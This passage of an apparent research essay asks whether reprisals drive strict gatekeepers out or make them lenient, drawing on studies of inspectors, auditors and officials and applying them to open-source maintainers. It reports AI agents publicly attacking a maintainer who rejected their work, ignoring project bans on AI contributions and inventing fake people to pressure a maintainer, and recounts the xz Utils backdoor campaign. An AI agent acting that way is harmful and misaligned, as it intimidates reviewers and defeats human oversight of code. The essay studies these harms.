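Ward and colleagues come closest, because they recorded whether a recent policy might have triggered a departure. Of the 16 local officials whose cases followed a mask mandate, ten left and six stayed. Of another 14 whose cases followed business closures or limits on gatherings, seven left. But an official who announced a mandate had not necessarily chosen it. The researchers also found these cases through news reports, so officials who quietly stayed after imposing a mandate are missing.

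Individual cases show both careful officials and officials who let mistakes through leaving their jobs. Issue One describes how Lisa Marra, the elections director in Cochise County, Arizona, resigned after a stand-off with the county's supervisors, who had illegally demanded that she release ballots for a hand count. She called her working environment "physically and emotionally threatening". Her resignation is what we would expect if reprisals drive out strict reviewers. But Issue One also mentions an elections director in another Arizona county who retired after the county certified results that she knew contained errors.

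There is some evidence about committed officials, who may also be stricter. The Elections & Voting Information Center's *From Scarcity to Safety* used the 2024 survey to study what makes officials want to leave. Safety concerns increased the wish to leave, mostly by making officials less satisfied with their jobs. Officials who felt effective in their work and strongly committed to public service were especially sensitive, and even small safety concerns could make them less satisfied and more likely to want to leave.

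This finding is a problem for the idea that attachment will keep strict reviewers in place. People who care a lot about a role may also be more hurt when it turns nasty. But the finding is about intentions. Also, a committed official can still be lenient, for instance by bending a rule to help a voter.

The turnover figures can still indicate how much damage selection might do. In large jurisdictions, four-year turnover rose from 35% to 46%, so the share leaving each year rose from about 10% to 14%. Suppose harassment caused the whole rise, and the same rates applied to the earlier example of 600 reviewers, half of them strict, who together reject 70% of bad work. If both types left more often, in proportion to how much they refused, the group would eventually reject about 69%. If all the extra departures were strict reviewers, 18% of them would leave each year, compared with 10% of the lenient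 ones, and the group would eventually reject about 64%.

Both results assume that half of all recruits are strict. If recruits were as likely to be strict as the current group, the decline would continue in either case. So even the increase in turnover seen in the worst-affected places would have a limited effect on standards, unless it also changed who applied or how the remaining gatekeepers decided.

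### From officials to volunteer reviewers

Most officials stayed through a good deal of abuse, but unpaid maintainers may not. Volunteers should be easier to drive out because they have no salary or pension to lose.

Election offices can also replace people more easily than most open-source projects can. Parks reports that close to 60% of the new election officials had already worked in elections, and almost 80% had worked in government. A software library with two maintainers usually has no trained deputy, so a single resignation could hurt it more than it would hurt a county.

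On the other hand, the officials faced worse attacks than reviewers have faced from AI agents. According to the Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026), 14% of election officials had received threats, and 65% of those had received one in person, most often at the office. An AI agent can't threaten anyone in person. Many health officials also found that their neighbours had turned against them, which must be harder to live with than a hostile post by a stranger's AI agent. Shambaugh said the matplotlib agent's post had never frightened him.

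People can also be driven out without a physical threat. Of the 52 officials in Ward and colleagues' file who faced a general backlash on social media, 37 left, compared with ten of the 30 who received threats to their safety. The groups overlap, and the file is too selective to show that insults do more harm than threats, but online abuse evidently accompanied many departures. An agent could also easily publish someone's personal details, but only one of the seven officials whose details were published left.

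Automated attacks might also last longer. Angry people eventually lose interest, and hostility towards officials tends to follow particular events, such as an election or a mask mandate. An agent can keep posting as long as its operator leaves it running, and a maintainer who refuses agents' work every week may never get a quiet period. But people may learn to ignore attacks that never stop, and unlike an election official, a maintainer can often block the account. No study of officials tested either possibility, because the harassment came from people.

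The studies of officials therefore give no reliable estimate of how many maintainers would quit. They suggest that maintainers who are already overworked, or who have something better to do, are the most likely to quit after an attack. Many others would find it easier to stop reviewing agents' work and continue with their other tasks.

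## Do threats and penalties leave more lenient gatekeepers behind?

Penalties for strictness can leave more lenient gatekeepers behind. Vehicle inspectors who failed more cars left their jobs sooner than lenient ones, and after the Mafia murdered local politicians in Italy, less qualified people won office. But gatekeepers who stay can also become more lenient, and in the few cases where the two effects can be compared, this second effect looks larger.

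### Inspectors who fail fewer cars stay longer

Many American states license private garages to test cars' exhaust. Drivers want a pass, while the harm from a polluting car is spread thinly across the public. A garage that passes an old car keeps a customer who will soon need repairs. An inspector who fails a lot of cars gets into arguments with drivers and costs the employer money. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) reports estimates from California, Mexico and New York which suggest that garages fraudulently pass 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail.

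Every inspector therefore has a record of decisions, unlike the health and election officials. Pierce and Snyder (2015), in *Unethical Demand and Employee Turnover*, used more than six million tests from one American metropolitan area between 2001 and 2004 and found 241 cases where an inspector moved to a new station after doing at least 500 tests elsewhere. They calculated the share of cars each inspector had passed before the move, adjusted for the cars' age and mileage, and classed the half with the lower pass rates as strict. They divided the stations the same way, then measured how long each inspector stayed.

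| Average stay | Strict station | Lenient station |
|---|---|---|
| Strict inspector | 208 days | 239 days |
| Lenient inspector | 252 days | 334 days |

Across both kinds of station, strict inspectors stayed about 222 days and lenient ones about 296. That difference is probably too large to be chance. The smaller differences in the table are less certain, and the 31-day difference between strict inspectors at strict stations and those at lenient ones could easily be luck.

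This is direct evidence of selection. Pierce and Snyder measured the inspectors' strictness before they arrived at the new workplace, so the workplace can't have caused it. A low pass rate might sometimes mean that an inspector was wrongly failing good cars to sell repairs, but faking a failed emissions test is much harder than faking a passed one.

If strict inspectors stay three quarters as long as lenient ones, they leave at about 1.3 times the rate. In the earlier example of 600 reviewers, with half of all recruits strict, that difference would eventually lower the share of bad work rejected from 70% to 67%.

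About 42% of the inspectors were still at their new station when the records ended, so they stayed longer than the records show. Lenient inspectors were still less likely to leave in a statistical model that allows for this. The sample leaves out anyone who stayed in one job throughout. The records also don't show whether inspectors resigned or lost their jobs. If strict inspectors lost their jobs because their bosses wanted more approvals, the pattern may not carry over to volunteer projects, where there may be no such boss.

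In the table, strict inspectors at strict stations have the shortest stays. Benjamin Schneider's theory that people leave groups they don't fit predicts that they would stay longest. Pierce and Snyder found no effect of fit after accounting for drivers' demand for leniency. But *Ethical fit, diversity, and attrition*, which also uses emissions tests, found that a match between an inspector's ethics and the station's strongly affects how long the inspector stays. So it is unclear how much a strict team protects its strict members.

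### How much colleagues matter

Inspectors also adapt to the place where they work. In *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, Pierce and Snyder (2008) followed 1,104 inspectors who worked at more than one station. They estimated each station's leniency from other inspectors' tests there, then checked whether the same person passed more cars at the more lenient station.

Car inspectors who changed stations adjusted their pass rates toward the new station's almost immediately, but only slightly. An inspector who moved from a station that passed 85% of cars to one that passed 95% of similar cars would raise their own pass rate by about 1.8 percentage points. The effect was more than three times as strong at large stations as at small ones, and inspectors who did the most tests adjusted about a quarter as much as the others.

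So inspectors made up less than a fifth of the difference between stations and otherwise kept their own standards. This somewhat eases the worry that a few departures will lower everyone else's standards. Suppose enough strict reviewers leave a project that the group's rejection rate for bad work falls from 70% to 63%. If the remaining reviewers responded like the inspectors, each one's rejection rate would fall by only about one percentage point.

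But the inspectors chose when and where to move, so the study isn't an experiment. Someone who already meant to go easier on drivers might have picked a lenient station. If so, colleagues matter even less than the figures suggest.

### When drivers can go elsewhere

A car-testing station has more to lose by failing a car if there is another station nearby. Bennett and colleagues tested whether nearby rivals make stations more lenient, using 28 million tests at 11,423 stations in New York State. On average, 93% of cars passed. Each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points, so about one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead.

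The effect is tiny, but several details suggest that competition caused it. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police force or a telephone company, didn't become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Competition raised pass rates for older cars, whose results were easier to fake, and had almost no effect on newer ones. New stations, which had few regular customers and often closed within two years, responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones.

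These results come mainly from comparing stations in different places. The higher pass rates could arise because existing stations became more lenient when rivals appeared, or because strict stations avoided crowded neighbourhoods or went out of business there.

*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) came closer to separating the two. In Chile, the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area, and between 2015 and 2024 it let new firms into 13 areas. The paper compares the same car's results at the same station before and after a rival arrived.

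The effect was much larger than in New York. Before a rival arrived, 90% of older cars passed the emissions test. Afterwards the pass rate rose by five percentage points, which halved the share that failed. Most of the change came when a station lost its local monopoly, and further rivals added little. This may explain the small effect in New York, where most stations already had competition. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many stations, they also found almost no effect.

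Fine-particle pollution rose by about 20% in the areas with new competitors, which suggests that rejections fell because stations had started passing cars that should have failed, not just because they had stopped failing good cars by mistake. Accidents did not increase, even though the stations also became more lenient about safety checks. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers may notice a mechanical fault anyway and either fix it or drive more carefully.

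The study tracks stations, not individual inspectors, so a station might have replaced its strict staff with lenient ones. But pass rates started rising about six months before the rival opened, apparently because stations wanted a reputation for easy passes by the time drivers had a choice. It seems unlikely that so many stations replaced their staff that early, so most of the rise probably came from existing inspectors becoming more lenient.

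Weekly surprise visits by government inspectors didn't stop the stations from being lenient. Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each area to a single firm, or assigning drivers to particular stations and charging them to switch. Either change would stop drivers from rewarding the most lenient station.

Only matplotlib's maintainers can merge a change into the library, so contributors already can't take it elsewhere unless they make a separate version. Within a project, assigning each pull request to a reviewer keeps contributors from choosing a lenient one, just as assigning drivers to stations keeps drivers from choosing a lenient station.

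### Auditors who report bad news

American auditors must say publicly if they find a serious weakness in a company's safeguards against accounting errors. This statement, called an adverse internal control opinion, is useful to investors but embarrassing to the company's managers. The company pays the auditor and can choose a different one the next year.

A company that receives an adverse opinion may well look for another auditor. Cowle and Rowe (2022), in *Don't Make Me Look Bad*, studied whether an audit office that issues adverse opinions also becomes less attractive to other companies. They measured how the office's business grew, excluding clients that had received an adverse opinion and then left.

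Audit offices that issued more adverse opinions grew more slowly. Colorado State University's *Auditors’ leniency may be tied to firm growth, research suggests* puts the effect at 2.8% lower growth in clients and 4.2% lower audit fees. In a 2019 draft, Cowle and Rowe estimated 2.2% lower growth in clients and 6.1% lower growth in fees for each additional adverse opinion, so the exact size depends on the analysis. The penalty lasted two years. It was larger when the criticised client was large and well known, perhaps because more potential clients heard about the opinion.

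Clients that left an audit office that issued many adverse opinions were more likely to move to one that issued few. This is similar to submissions drifting towards lenient reviewers, but it is slow because only about 5% of companies change auditor each year.

Strict auditors may also become more lenient. Cowle and Rowe found that strict offices regained some of their lost growth when they issued fewer adverse opinions, which gives them a reason to be less strict. After the rules came in, about 16% of all internal control opinions were adverse, and by 2018 that had fallen to about 5%. But companies may have fixed their weaknesses, so the fall is poor evidence that auditors became less strict.

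An accounting firm can pass the penalty on to the person who made the decision. *What Happens to Partners Who Issue Adverse Internal Control Opinions?* (Bakke, Cowle and colleagues, 2025) found that partners, the senior accountants who lead audits, were more likely to have their assignments changed the year after they issued an adverse opinion on any client's internal controls. Their new set of clients paid lower fees and was less prestigious. *When Reporting Internal Control Problems Costs Audit Partners* (Bakke and Rowe, 2026), a summary of this research, adds that the penalty seems greater if the client is important to the firm's income and outside the four largest accounting firms.

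Strict partners therefore keep their jobs but decide fewer of the most important cases, so the attrition is partial. The penalty may also discourage partners from issuing the next adverse opinion, as Bakke and Rowe warn. But a firm might move a partner because the relationship with the client has broken down, not as a punishment.

### Murders of Italian politicians

In these cases, gatekeepers risked losing business or good assignments. Organised crime in Italy has used much harsher methods, and researchers have studied who takes office after a murder and how politicians then behave.

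In *Strike one to educate one hundred*, Daniele (2019) studied the murders of local politicians by criminal organisations. If murders make office less attractive to people with good alternatives, the politicians elected afterwards should be less qualified. In an earlier version of the paper, which covers Italian municipalities from 1985 to 2012, Daniele found a strong fall in the education and similar qualifications of politicians elected for the first time.

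The politicians were new, so the result must reflect who entered politics rather than existing politicians changing their behaviour. This fits the prediction in *Plata o Plomo?* that threats deter able candidates. The effect also appeared in nearby municipalities where nobody had been murdered, so a threat can apparently discourage people who have only heard about it.

The study suggests that violence lowers the quality of the people who enter politics, but it doesn't show that the new politicians were more willing to do criminals favours. Mayors may give in to the Mafia or resist it whatever their education.

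The violence also tends to come early in a politician's term. Bocconi University's *Mafia only threatens during election cycles*, which describes later research by Daniele, reports that attacks on politicians are 25% more likely in the four weeks after the election of a new mayor. The attackers seem to want newcomers to know the consequences of opposing them before making many decisions.

In *Organized Crime, Violence, and Politics*, Alesina, Piccolo and Pinotti (2018) studied softening among national politicians. They collected 8,833 parliamentary speeches by 318 members elected in Sicily between 1948 and 2008, and counted how often each member mentioned the Mafia or similar organisations. Politicians hardly ever praise the Mafia in parliament, so those who mention it usually want something done about it.

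Mafia murders generally led members of parliament to talk about the Mafia more, but murders of politicians, party activists or trade unionists had the opposite effect. Each of these political murders in the year before an election was associated with about 0.14 fewer mentions of the Mafia per 1,000 words in the next parliament than a murder of somebody else. That is about a quarter of the average of 0.53 mentions.

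Left-wing members, whom the Mafia traditionally opposed, usually spoke about it most and had the most to fear. Alesina and colleagues compared speeches by the same member at different times. Their estimates imply that a left-wing member mentioned the Mafia about 0.8 more times per 1,000 words than usual in the two weeks after an ordinary Mafia murder, but no more than usual after a political one.

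Most of the pattern is softening, in that the same people went quiet. When Alesina and colleagues compared left-wing members without following individuals, the difference between the two kinds of murder was about 1.2 mentions per 1,000 words. When they followed individuals, it was about 0.8. The exact split is uncertain because these estimates are imprecise and the extra effect on left-wing members is only weakly significant once individuals are followed.

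There was also some selection. A political murder in the year before an election cut the left's share of the vote in that municipality by just over two percentage points. Left-wing members mentioned the Mafia about twice as often as others, so losing them would reduce mentions of it in parliament. But the effect is small. Even if the left lost that share of the vote across all of Sicily, and a matching share of seats, the average would fall by only about 0.01 mentions per 1,000 words, compared with the fall of 0.14 that followed a political murder.

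The murders also had little effect on what kind of person entered parliament. The members elected afterwards were slightly younger and less experienced, but no less educated. This contrasts with Daniele's result for local politicians. The difference may be because members of parliament have better police protection than town councillors, and a more attractive job. If so, threats will damage recruitment most in roles that offer little protection and little reward, as much volunteer reviewing does.

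### When leniency stops paying

If penalties for strictness mainly make gatekeepers more lenient, removing the penalties should make the same people stricter fairly quickly. If the strict gatekeepers have left, strictness should take longer to return, because somebody has to recruit new ones.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested such a change in a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Industrial plants there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution, so an auditor who reported bad results risked losing the work. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher.

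For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors then reported more truthfully and wrongly passed far fewer plants as compliant. The plants also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

The reform changed the auditors' incentives much more than it changed the pool of auditors, so many of them must have been able to do honest work all along. This is good evidence that their earlier leniency came from softening, and that better incentives can reverse it within a couple of years.

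Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so it's hard to say how much each contributed. With random assignment and central payment, plants could no longer penalize auditors for honest reports. The repeat measurements, which added a penalty for dishonesty, might have worked even if plants had kept choosing their auditors. An open-source project can assign pull requests to reviewers at random, but few volunteer projects have anyone to recheck each accepted change.

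American accounting firms also became stricter under outside checks. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates them, inspects a sample of their audits. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017) found that firms issued more adverse opinions after inspectors found more faults in their internal control audits. The analysis allows for lasting differences between firms, so the result can't be explained simply by strict firms receiving more criticism. As in Chile, though, a firm can change its behaviour by changing its staff, so the result doesn't show how far individual auditors altered their standards.

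The Gujarat result suggests that a project whose reviewers approve too much may not need to replace them if it can reduce the harm they face for refusing approval.

### Which penalty is most like an AI agent's attack?

The commercial evidence applies poorly to most volunteer maintainers. A garage that fails a car may lose years of repair work, but a maintainer who rejects a stranger's pull request loses no income and saves some time. The evidence applies better to companies that want outside contributions to their projects and to firms paid to check software. An operator can make these reviewers more lenient without any attack by its AI agent, just by taking the work to someone who will approve it.

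A public attack works more like a threat, because it targets one person for a particular decision and can show others what might happen to them. The Italian research is therefore more relevant to how fear spreads. But the Mafia killed people, whereas the agent that attacked Shambaugh wrote a blog post, so the size of the effects in Italy can't be used to estimate how many maintainers would stay away or go quiet after a smear.

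The audit partners are probably the closest match in severity. They faced no physical danger, but a justified refusal could damage their careers. A partner's own firm can impose the penalty directly because it controls assignments, while an agent has to convince somebody else, such as an employer or a future client, that the maintainer behaved badly. If an employer believed the agent and moved the maintainer to less important work, the two cases would be very similar, but if the employer ignored it, the maintainer would lose only time and peace of mind.

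The Italian speeches suggest that a reviewer who faces attacks like this may respond with silence, which is easy to overlook. Members of parliament could stop mentioning the Mafia without having to praise it or vote for it. A maintainer can do much the same by leaving an agent's pull request open without comment.

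## Has open-source review become weaker or stricter since AI agents arrived?

Open-source projects have adopted stricter rules on AI since 2025, and they merge a smaller share of the changes that strangers send in. But nobody has measured whether reviewers now catch more of the bad changes. Some maintainers have left or stepped back, and those who explained why mostly blamed workload and quarrels over AI, not attacks by agents.

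### Merge rates in 2025

The best data come from *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, in which Afroz, Miller and colleagues collected 1.2 million pull requests and 820,000 issues (bug reports and requests) from 294 popular GitHub projects between January 2023 and December 2025. AI tools had spread everywhere, so they had no similar group of projects without AI to use as a comparison. Instead, they fitted a statistical model to each measure's weekly levels in 2023 and 2024, including the normal ups and downs, and used it to project what 2025 would have looked like without AI. Their estimate of AI's effect is the difference between that projection and the actual figures.

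| | Pull requests per week | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| All contributors | +6.8% | −1.1% |
| Repeat contributors | +6.9% | −3.5% |
| One-time contributors | +5.8% | −18.2% |

One-time contributors are people who submitted exactly one pull request or issue to a project. The 18.18% fall is relative to the projection, so projects merged about 40% of these people's pull requests instead of the projected rate of about 50%. That is a big change for newcomers, but they sent only about one in 18 of all pull requests.

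The smaller falls are less certain. The merge rate fell by about three percentage points for repeat contributors and nine for one-time contributors, so the overall rate should have fallen by about three. The model's estimate of the overall fall was only one point, because it projected each group separately.

Afroz and colleagues checked their method by pretending that the AI surge began in January 2024. This test showed no false effect on pull requests, but it did show one on issues. The method also can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed in 2025, and the researchers never observed who used AI. They removed accounts labelled as bots, so the results mostly describe people using AI tools, plus any agents that ran on ordinary accounts.

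The merge rate can fall because submissions get worse, even if review is no stricter. Suppose reviewers reject 90% of bad submissions and 10% of good ones. If half of the submissions are good, reviewers merge 50% of them. If only 37.5% are good, reviewers with the same standards merge 40%. Worse submissions could therefore explain the whole fall for one-time contributors.

Submissions probably got worse. The discussions that Afroz and colleagues analysed include complaints about AI-made screenshots of features that didn't exist. In another case, someone opened a nonsensical bug report and then a pull request to "fix" it. The pull request broke the project by deleting large blocks of code.

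### How reviewers say they have changed

Reviewers say they check AI-made changes more carefully than they used to. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-made ones became common. Of the 200 who described a new habit, 63% had started checking more deeply, for example by running the code themselves, and 60% had started asking for reasons, disclosure of AI use or a person who would take responsibility. One respondent used to glance over tests but now reviews them "with maximum scrutiny".

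But people tend to describe their own work favourably, and a survey of reviewers is likely to miss those who have already quit. Deeper checks also take longer. Of the respondents who had changed their habits, 45% had started limiting their workload, such as by asking for smaller changes or refusing to start a review until the contributor met basic conditions.

Afroz and colleagues also interviewed 11 maintainers and drew up a list of 11 possible responses to the flood of AI-made work. They then asked 229 practitioners how likely they were to adopt each one. The most popular were stricter automated tests (73%) and closing suspicious submissions without review (71%). Two thirds favoured making contributors show that they understood their own changes. The least popular was spreading the work over more people (34%).

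The popular responses are easy to adopt because they need no new volunteers, but they can turn away good work. One maintainer said, "If it looks like it is AI-generated, we will just close the PR." Applied consistently, that policy would make review of AI-made work stricter, but it would also wrongly reject more contributions.

Afroz and colleagues also worry about a slower effect. Maintainers usually start as newcomers who send in small, clumsy changes. A project that stops accepting these may seem to cope well for years and then have nobody to replace the maintainers who retire. In that case, a rule that makes review stricter now would reduce the number of reviewers later.

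### More rules, but few outright bans

Most projects that have written rules about AI allow it under certain conditions. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli searched the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub and found rules in 245 of them. They added 36 well-known projects and organisations, for a total of 281 policies. Of these, 83% permitted or encouraged AI-made code and 15% banned it. About two thirds required a person to be heavily involved, for example by reviewing and testing the code, and nearly half required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

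Open-source projects' AI policies are very new. Of 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, 8 date from 2025 and 84 from 2026. Projects had already revised half of these files, often to tighten quality controls or restrict the use of AI.

Hora and colleagues see no trend towards bans, since 83% of the policies in their sample were permissive, compared with 78% of the 118 policies in an earlier study. The two samples differ, so the increase doesn't show that projects have become more relaxed. Adopting a permissive policy can also make a project stricter, for example if it had no rule in 2024 and now accepts AI-made code only from people who disclose the AI use and can explain the code.

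Few of the rules deal with agents that act alone. In the policies, Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures against low-quality AI work. Nearly half were promises to close pull requests aggressively, and a fifth were threats to ban users. Only about 26 barred fully autonomous agents.

*Regulating the Machine Contributor* compares the policies of six organisations and finds that only LLVM, a compiler project, and matplotlib addressed such agents. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh also sent a change to SymPy, a mathematics library whose policy assumed that a human was behind every contribution. Someone proposed an amendment to the policy two days after the attack, but by May SymPy had closed it without merging it.

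The same comparison scores each policy from 0 to 5 on how well it protects reviewers from too much work. No organisation scored above 2, and three scored 0. So most of these rules set obligations for contributors but do little to limit how much a reviewer has to read.

### Do agents obey the rules?

AI agents rarely look for a project's rules, and they hardly ever stop work because of a ban. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave agents real tasks in copies of 49 projects that had rules about AI. The agents ran on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The agents opened the file containing the relevant rule in 12 of 347 runs (3.5%), not counting runs where the software loaded the rule automatically.

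In projects that banned AI contributions, an agent passed the test if it declined to contribute and gave the ban as its reason. No agent passed in 118 runs. When the researchers put the text of the ban into a file that the agents read automatically, GPT-5.5 declined in 3 of 30 runs, and the other models never did. Finally, once agents had finished the work, the researchers told them it broke the ban and asked them to withdraw it. Sonnet 4.6 withdrew its work in 7 of 30 runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

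The agents were much better at following rules that required an extra step. After one reminder that they had broken a rule, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 disclosed their use of AI almost every time. Agents seem more willing to add a step to a task than to abandon it.

Newer models may behave better. The agents were also working for a user who had asked for the change, and the test stopped before anyone submitted it to a real project, so a careful user could still have stepped in. But if agents behave similarly outside the test, a written ban won't stop their submissions, and a person or a program will still have to reject each one. A ban makes that decision quicker, but it may also increase the number of refusals, and each refusal carries some risk of reprisal.

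### Pull requests that maintainers call slop

In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that had a title or label such as "slop" or "ai spam". They found 1,786 up to July 2026, including 62 in January 2026 and more than 300 in each of the last three months.

Projects merged fewer than 1% of these pull requests and closed half of the rejected ones within about six hours. Maintainers can therefore reject obvious junk quickly, but this doesn't show that they have become stricter. They mostly use the label for work they have decided to reject, so the merge rate was bound to be low. Bad changes that fooled a reviewer never got the label.

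The problem was also very concentrated. The labelled pull requests came from only 76 of the 10,000 projects, and two projects, Transformers and Click, accounted for 42% of the labelled pull requests. The true number of affected projects must be higher, because many maintainers close such work without using these words, but a typical project in the study may still have had very little of it.

### AI-made changes that no human reviews

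Nobody has a reliable figure for how many AI-made changes get no human review. Rahman and colleagues cite research showing that many AI-made pull requests receive no review, and that other AI tools do a substantial part of the work of reviewing the rest.

*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) has the figure that comes closest to answering this question. Of the 33,707 pull requests it analysed, which agents had opened in 2,807 projects, 28% were merged within a minute, too fast for anyone to read the change properly after it arrived.

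Almost all of these instant merges involved OpenAI's Codex. Projects merged 43% of its pull requests within a minute, compared with 3% for Claude, 1% for Devin and 0.1% for GitHub Copilot. A likely reason is that many Codex users looked at the change before opening the pull request, then merged it into their own project. If so, the only person who checked the code was the one who had asked for it.

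The instant merges were usually small and less likely than others to touch important settings. They are also weak evidence of how projects treat strangers, because a stranger can't merge anything. The share of unreviewed work could still be higher than 28%, because a pull request can wait a week and then be merged without anybody reading it.

Afroz and colleagues found that repeat contributors sent 497 of the roughly 520 extra pull requests per week. Their merge rate fell only slightly, so projects merged about 3% more changes from them than the model had projected, and about 13% fewer from one-time contributors. These figures don't show whether the quality of repeat contributors' work changed. If AI made their work worse too, projects may have become stricter with one-time contributors while accepting more bad changes from repeat contributors.

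### Projects that closed their doors

Some projects now stop unwanted submissions before a reviewer has to read them. For six years, the project behind the data-transfer tool curl paid people who reported security flaws. It ended the payments in January 2026, after AI-made reports reduced the share of valid reports from about one in six to one in 20 or 30, according to Afroz and colleagues. They also report that the project behind Ghostty, a program for typing commands, requires contributors to disclose AI use and understand their code, and punishes those who send careless AI-made work.

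The drawing library tldraw went further, announcing in January 2026 that it would automatically close pull requests from outsiders. Raskin and colleagues note that GitHub now lets any project turn off pull requests or limit how many an outsider can have open at once. They add that Codeberg, a smaller code-hosting site, bans AI-made contributions in its terms of service, and that some communities require an existing member to vouch for a newcomer.

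The ESLint project, which maintains a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes, cut back in a different way by ending its programme that paid contributors. Gooding (2026), in *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration*, links the decision to how AI is changing the way developers work together. Ending the programme removes one reason for capable people to stay involved, though it doesn't shut strangers out.

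Rejecting all outside submissions keeps out the good ones too. A small team with plenty of its own ideas may find this worthwhile, but a project that depends on strangers to fix bugs would lose a lot. Ending a bounty is less drastic because anyone can still report a flaw, and it gives people who send junk for money less reason to do so.

### Does a rule protect the person who applies it?

A written rule does little to protect reviewers who still have to apply it themselves. Shambaugh closed the agent's pull request under matplotlib's existing policy, and the agent attacked him by name anyway. Of the pull requests labelled as slop, maintainers closed 90% and bots 6%, so most refusals still had a person's name on them.

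When a pull request is closed automatically, an angry contributor has no obvious person to blame, and a project that has switched off pull requests has none to refuse. But bots make mistakes, so somebody usually has to hear appeals. The bot that closes pull requests for Electron, a toolkit for desktop apps, invites people to resubmit if they think it was wrong. Whoever handles the resubmission is again exposed to reprisal, though there should be fewer of these cases.

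A vouching system moves the risk of reprisal from reviewers to members who decline to vouch. Newcomers who can't get in may resent those members, but no member has formally rejected them, and they may not know whom to blame.

Somebody also has to propose the rule, defend it in public and answer objections. A reviewer might face a few dozen annoyed contributors one at a time, while whoever proposes a ban may face all its opponents in the same week. The rule can therefore protect many reviewers but expose the person who wrote it to more hostility.

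### Emmanuele Bassi and GNOME

This happened at GNOME, a free desktop for Linux computers, in November 2026. Earlier that year Emmanuele Bassi, one of its leading developers, had written an AI policy for GTK, the toolkit that GNOME's programs use to draw windows and buttons. In *Exit Music for a Film*, Bassi (2026) says he saw the policy as "harm reduction", a compromise that didn't make him happy but that he hoped would shield GTK from the worst submissions.

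GNOME had no default AI policy for projects without one of their own. On 19 November Bassi proposed a default that barred people from using AI models in their public contributions but allowed private use. Any project could replace it with its own rule. According to *Please Do Not Ban AI-Assisted Issue Reports* (2026), many GNOME projects had already copied a stricter policy, which banned AI-made code, documentation, issues and artwork.

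Bassi expected an argument from some users of AI tools, who he writes "will react badly whenever they are told 'no'". He also expected threats from managers whose companies pay for work on GNOME, and he describes one manager's comment as a "not-so-thinly veiled threat about resource allocation". He says neither is why he stepped back.

Bassi stopped because of a comment by Allan Day, the acting head of the GNOME Foundation. He took Day to mean that he should have first consulted the community, especially the Foundation's corporate partners, who might take their resources elsewhere. Bassi thought somebody with so much more power than the other participants should not have brought corporate concerns into the discussion. Soon afterwards, someone complained in another comment that the proposal was dividing the community and had come too early. Bassi had been dealing with these arguments for a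 year.

Day (2026) replied on 7 December in *On the AI RFC*. He wrote that he had commented as an ordinary member and that the Foundation had no position on the policy. He said he had wanted the partners' views as information, not as a veto. Bassi had wondered whether Day was following instructions from his employer, Red Hat, and Day said this was "entirely false". He also apologised for not handling the situation better.

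By then Bassi had withdrawn the proposal and stepped back from GNOME. yorshka (2026) reports in *Эммануэль Басси покидает GNOME*, a news item on a Russian Linux site, that Bassi also cited burnout and a flood of junk submissions and bug reports. He asked others to take over several components that he had led or maintained alone. Day writes that "a number of volunteers" stepped back over the dispute, but he doesn't name the others or say which side they were on.

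The threat about resources was pressure rather than reprisal, because GNOME hadn't yet decided on the policy. It came from a person and threatened the project's funding more than Bassi himself. No AI agent was involved, except perhaps in producing some of the junk. Bassi's case is closer to Albert Hirschman's account of why people leave organisations, because he tried to change GNOME from within, concluded that he couldn't, and left.

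Even so, GNOME may have lost someone who would have refused a lot of AI-made work. If most of the others who stepped back also opposed AI, the remaining group will be more willing to accept it. This selection effect would occur even if no agent had retaliated against anyone. But people who object to AI aren't necessarily good at spotting bad code, so the effect on strictness is uncertain.

### The pressure on the maintainer of xz Utils

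People pressured tired maintainers long before AI agents could. In 2022 Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils, a set of file-compression programs included in most versions of Linux, almost alone and without pay. Someone using the name Jia Tan had been sending him helpful changes since 2021.

Several other accounts then complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and urged him to let someone else take over. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and reminded them that the project was an unpaid hobby. He gradually gave Tan more responsibility, and by 2023 Tan could approve changes and publish new versions.

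In February 2024, Tan released a version containing a hidden backdoor that could have let an attacker into a huge number of computers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it in March after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual. Most Linux systems had not yet adopted the new version. Nobody has publicly identified Tan. Investigators widely suspect that the complaining accounts were fake and belonged to the same operation, since they had little other history and soon disappeared.

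The agent that AISI tested in July 2026 similarly invented people to pressure a maintainer. Creating the fake accounts around XZ Utils and building up Tan's reputation took people more than two years, but an AI agent might do much of that work with little effort. One comment in the discussions that Afroz and colleagues collected warns that people are already building realistic GitHub profiles for this purpose.

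The pressure worked on Collin largely because he had too much to do, and an overworked maintainer is likely to be less choosy about who joins. He wasn't driven out and didn't start approving bad work from strangers, but the helper he accepted turned out to be the attacker. Anyone counting reviewers would have seen an improvement, because the project went from one maintainer to two.

### Is the number of reviewers falling?

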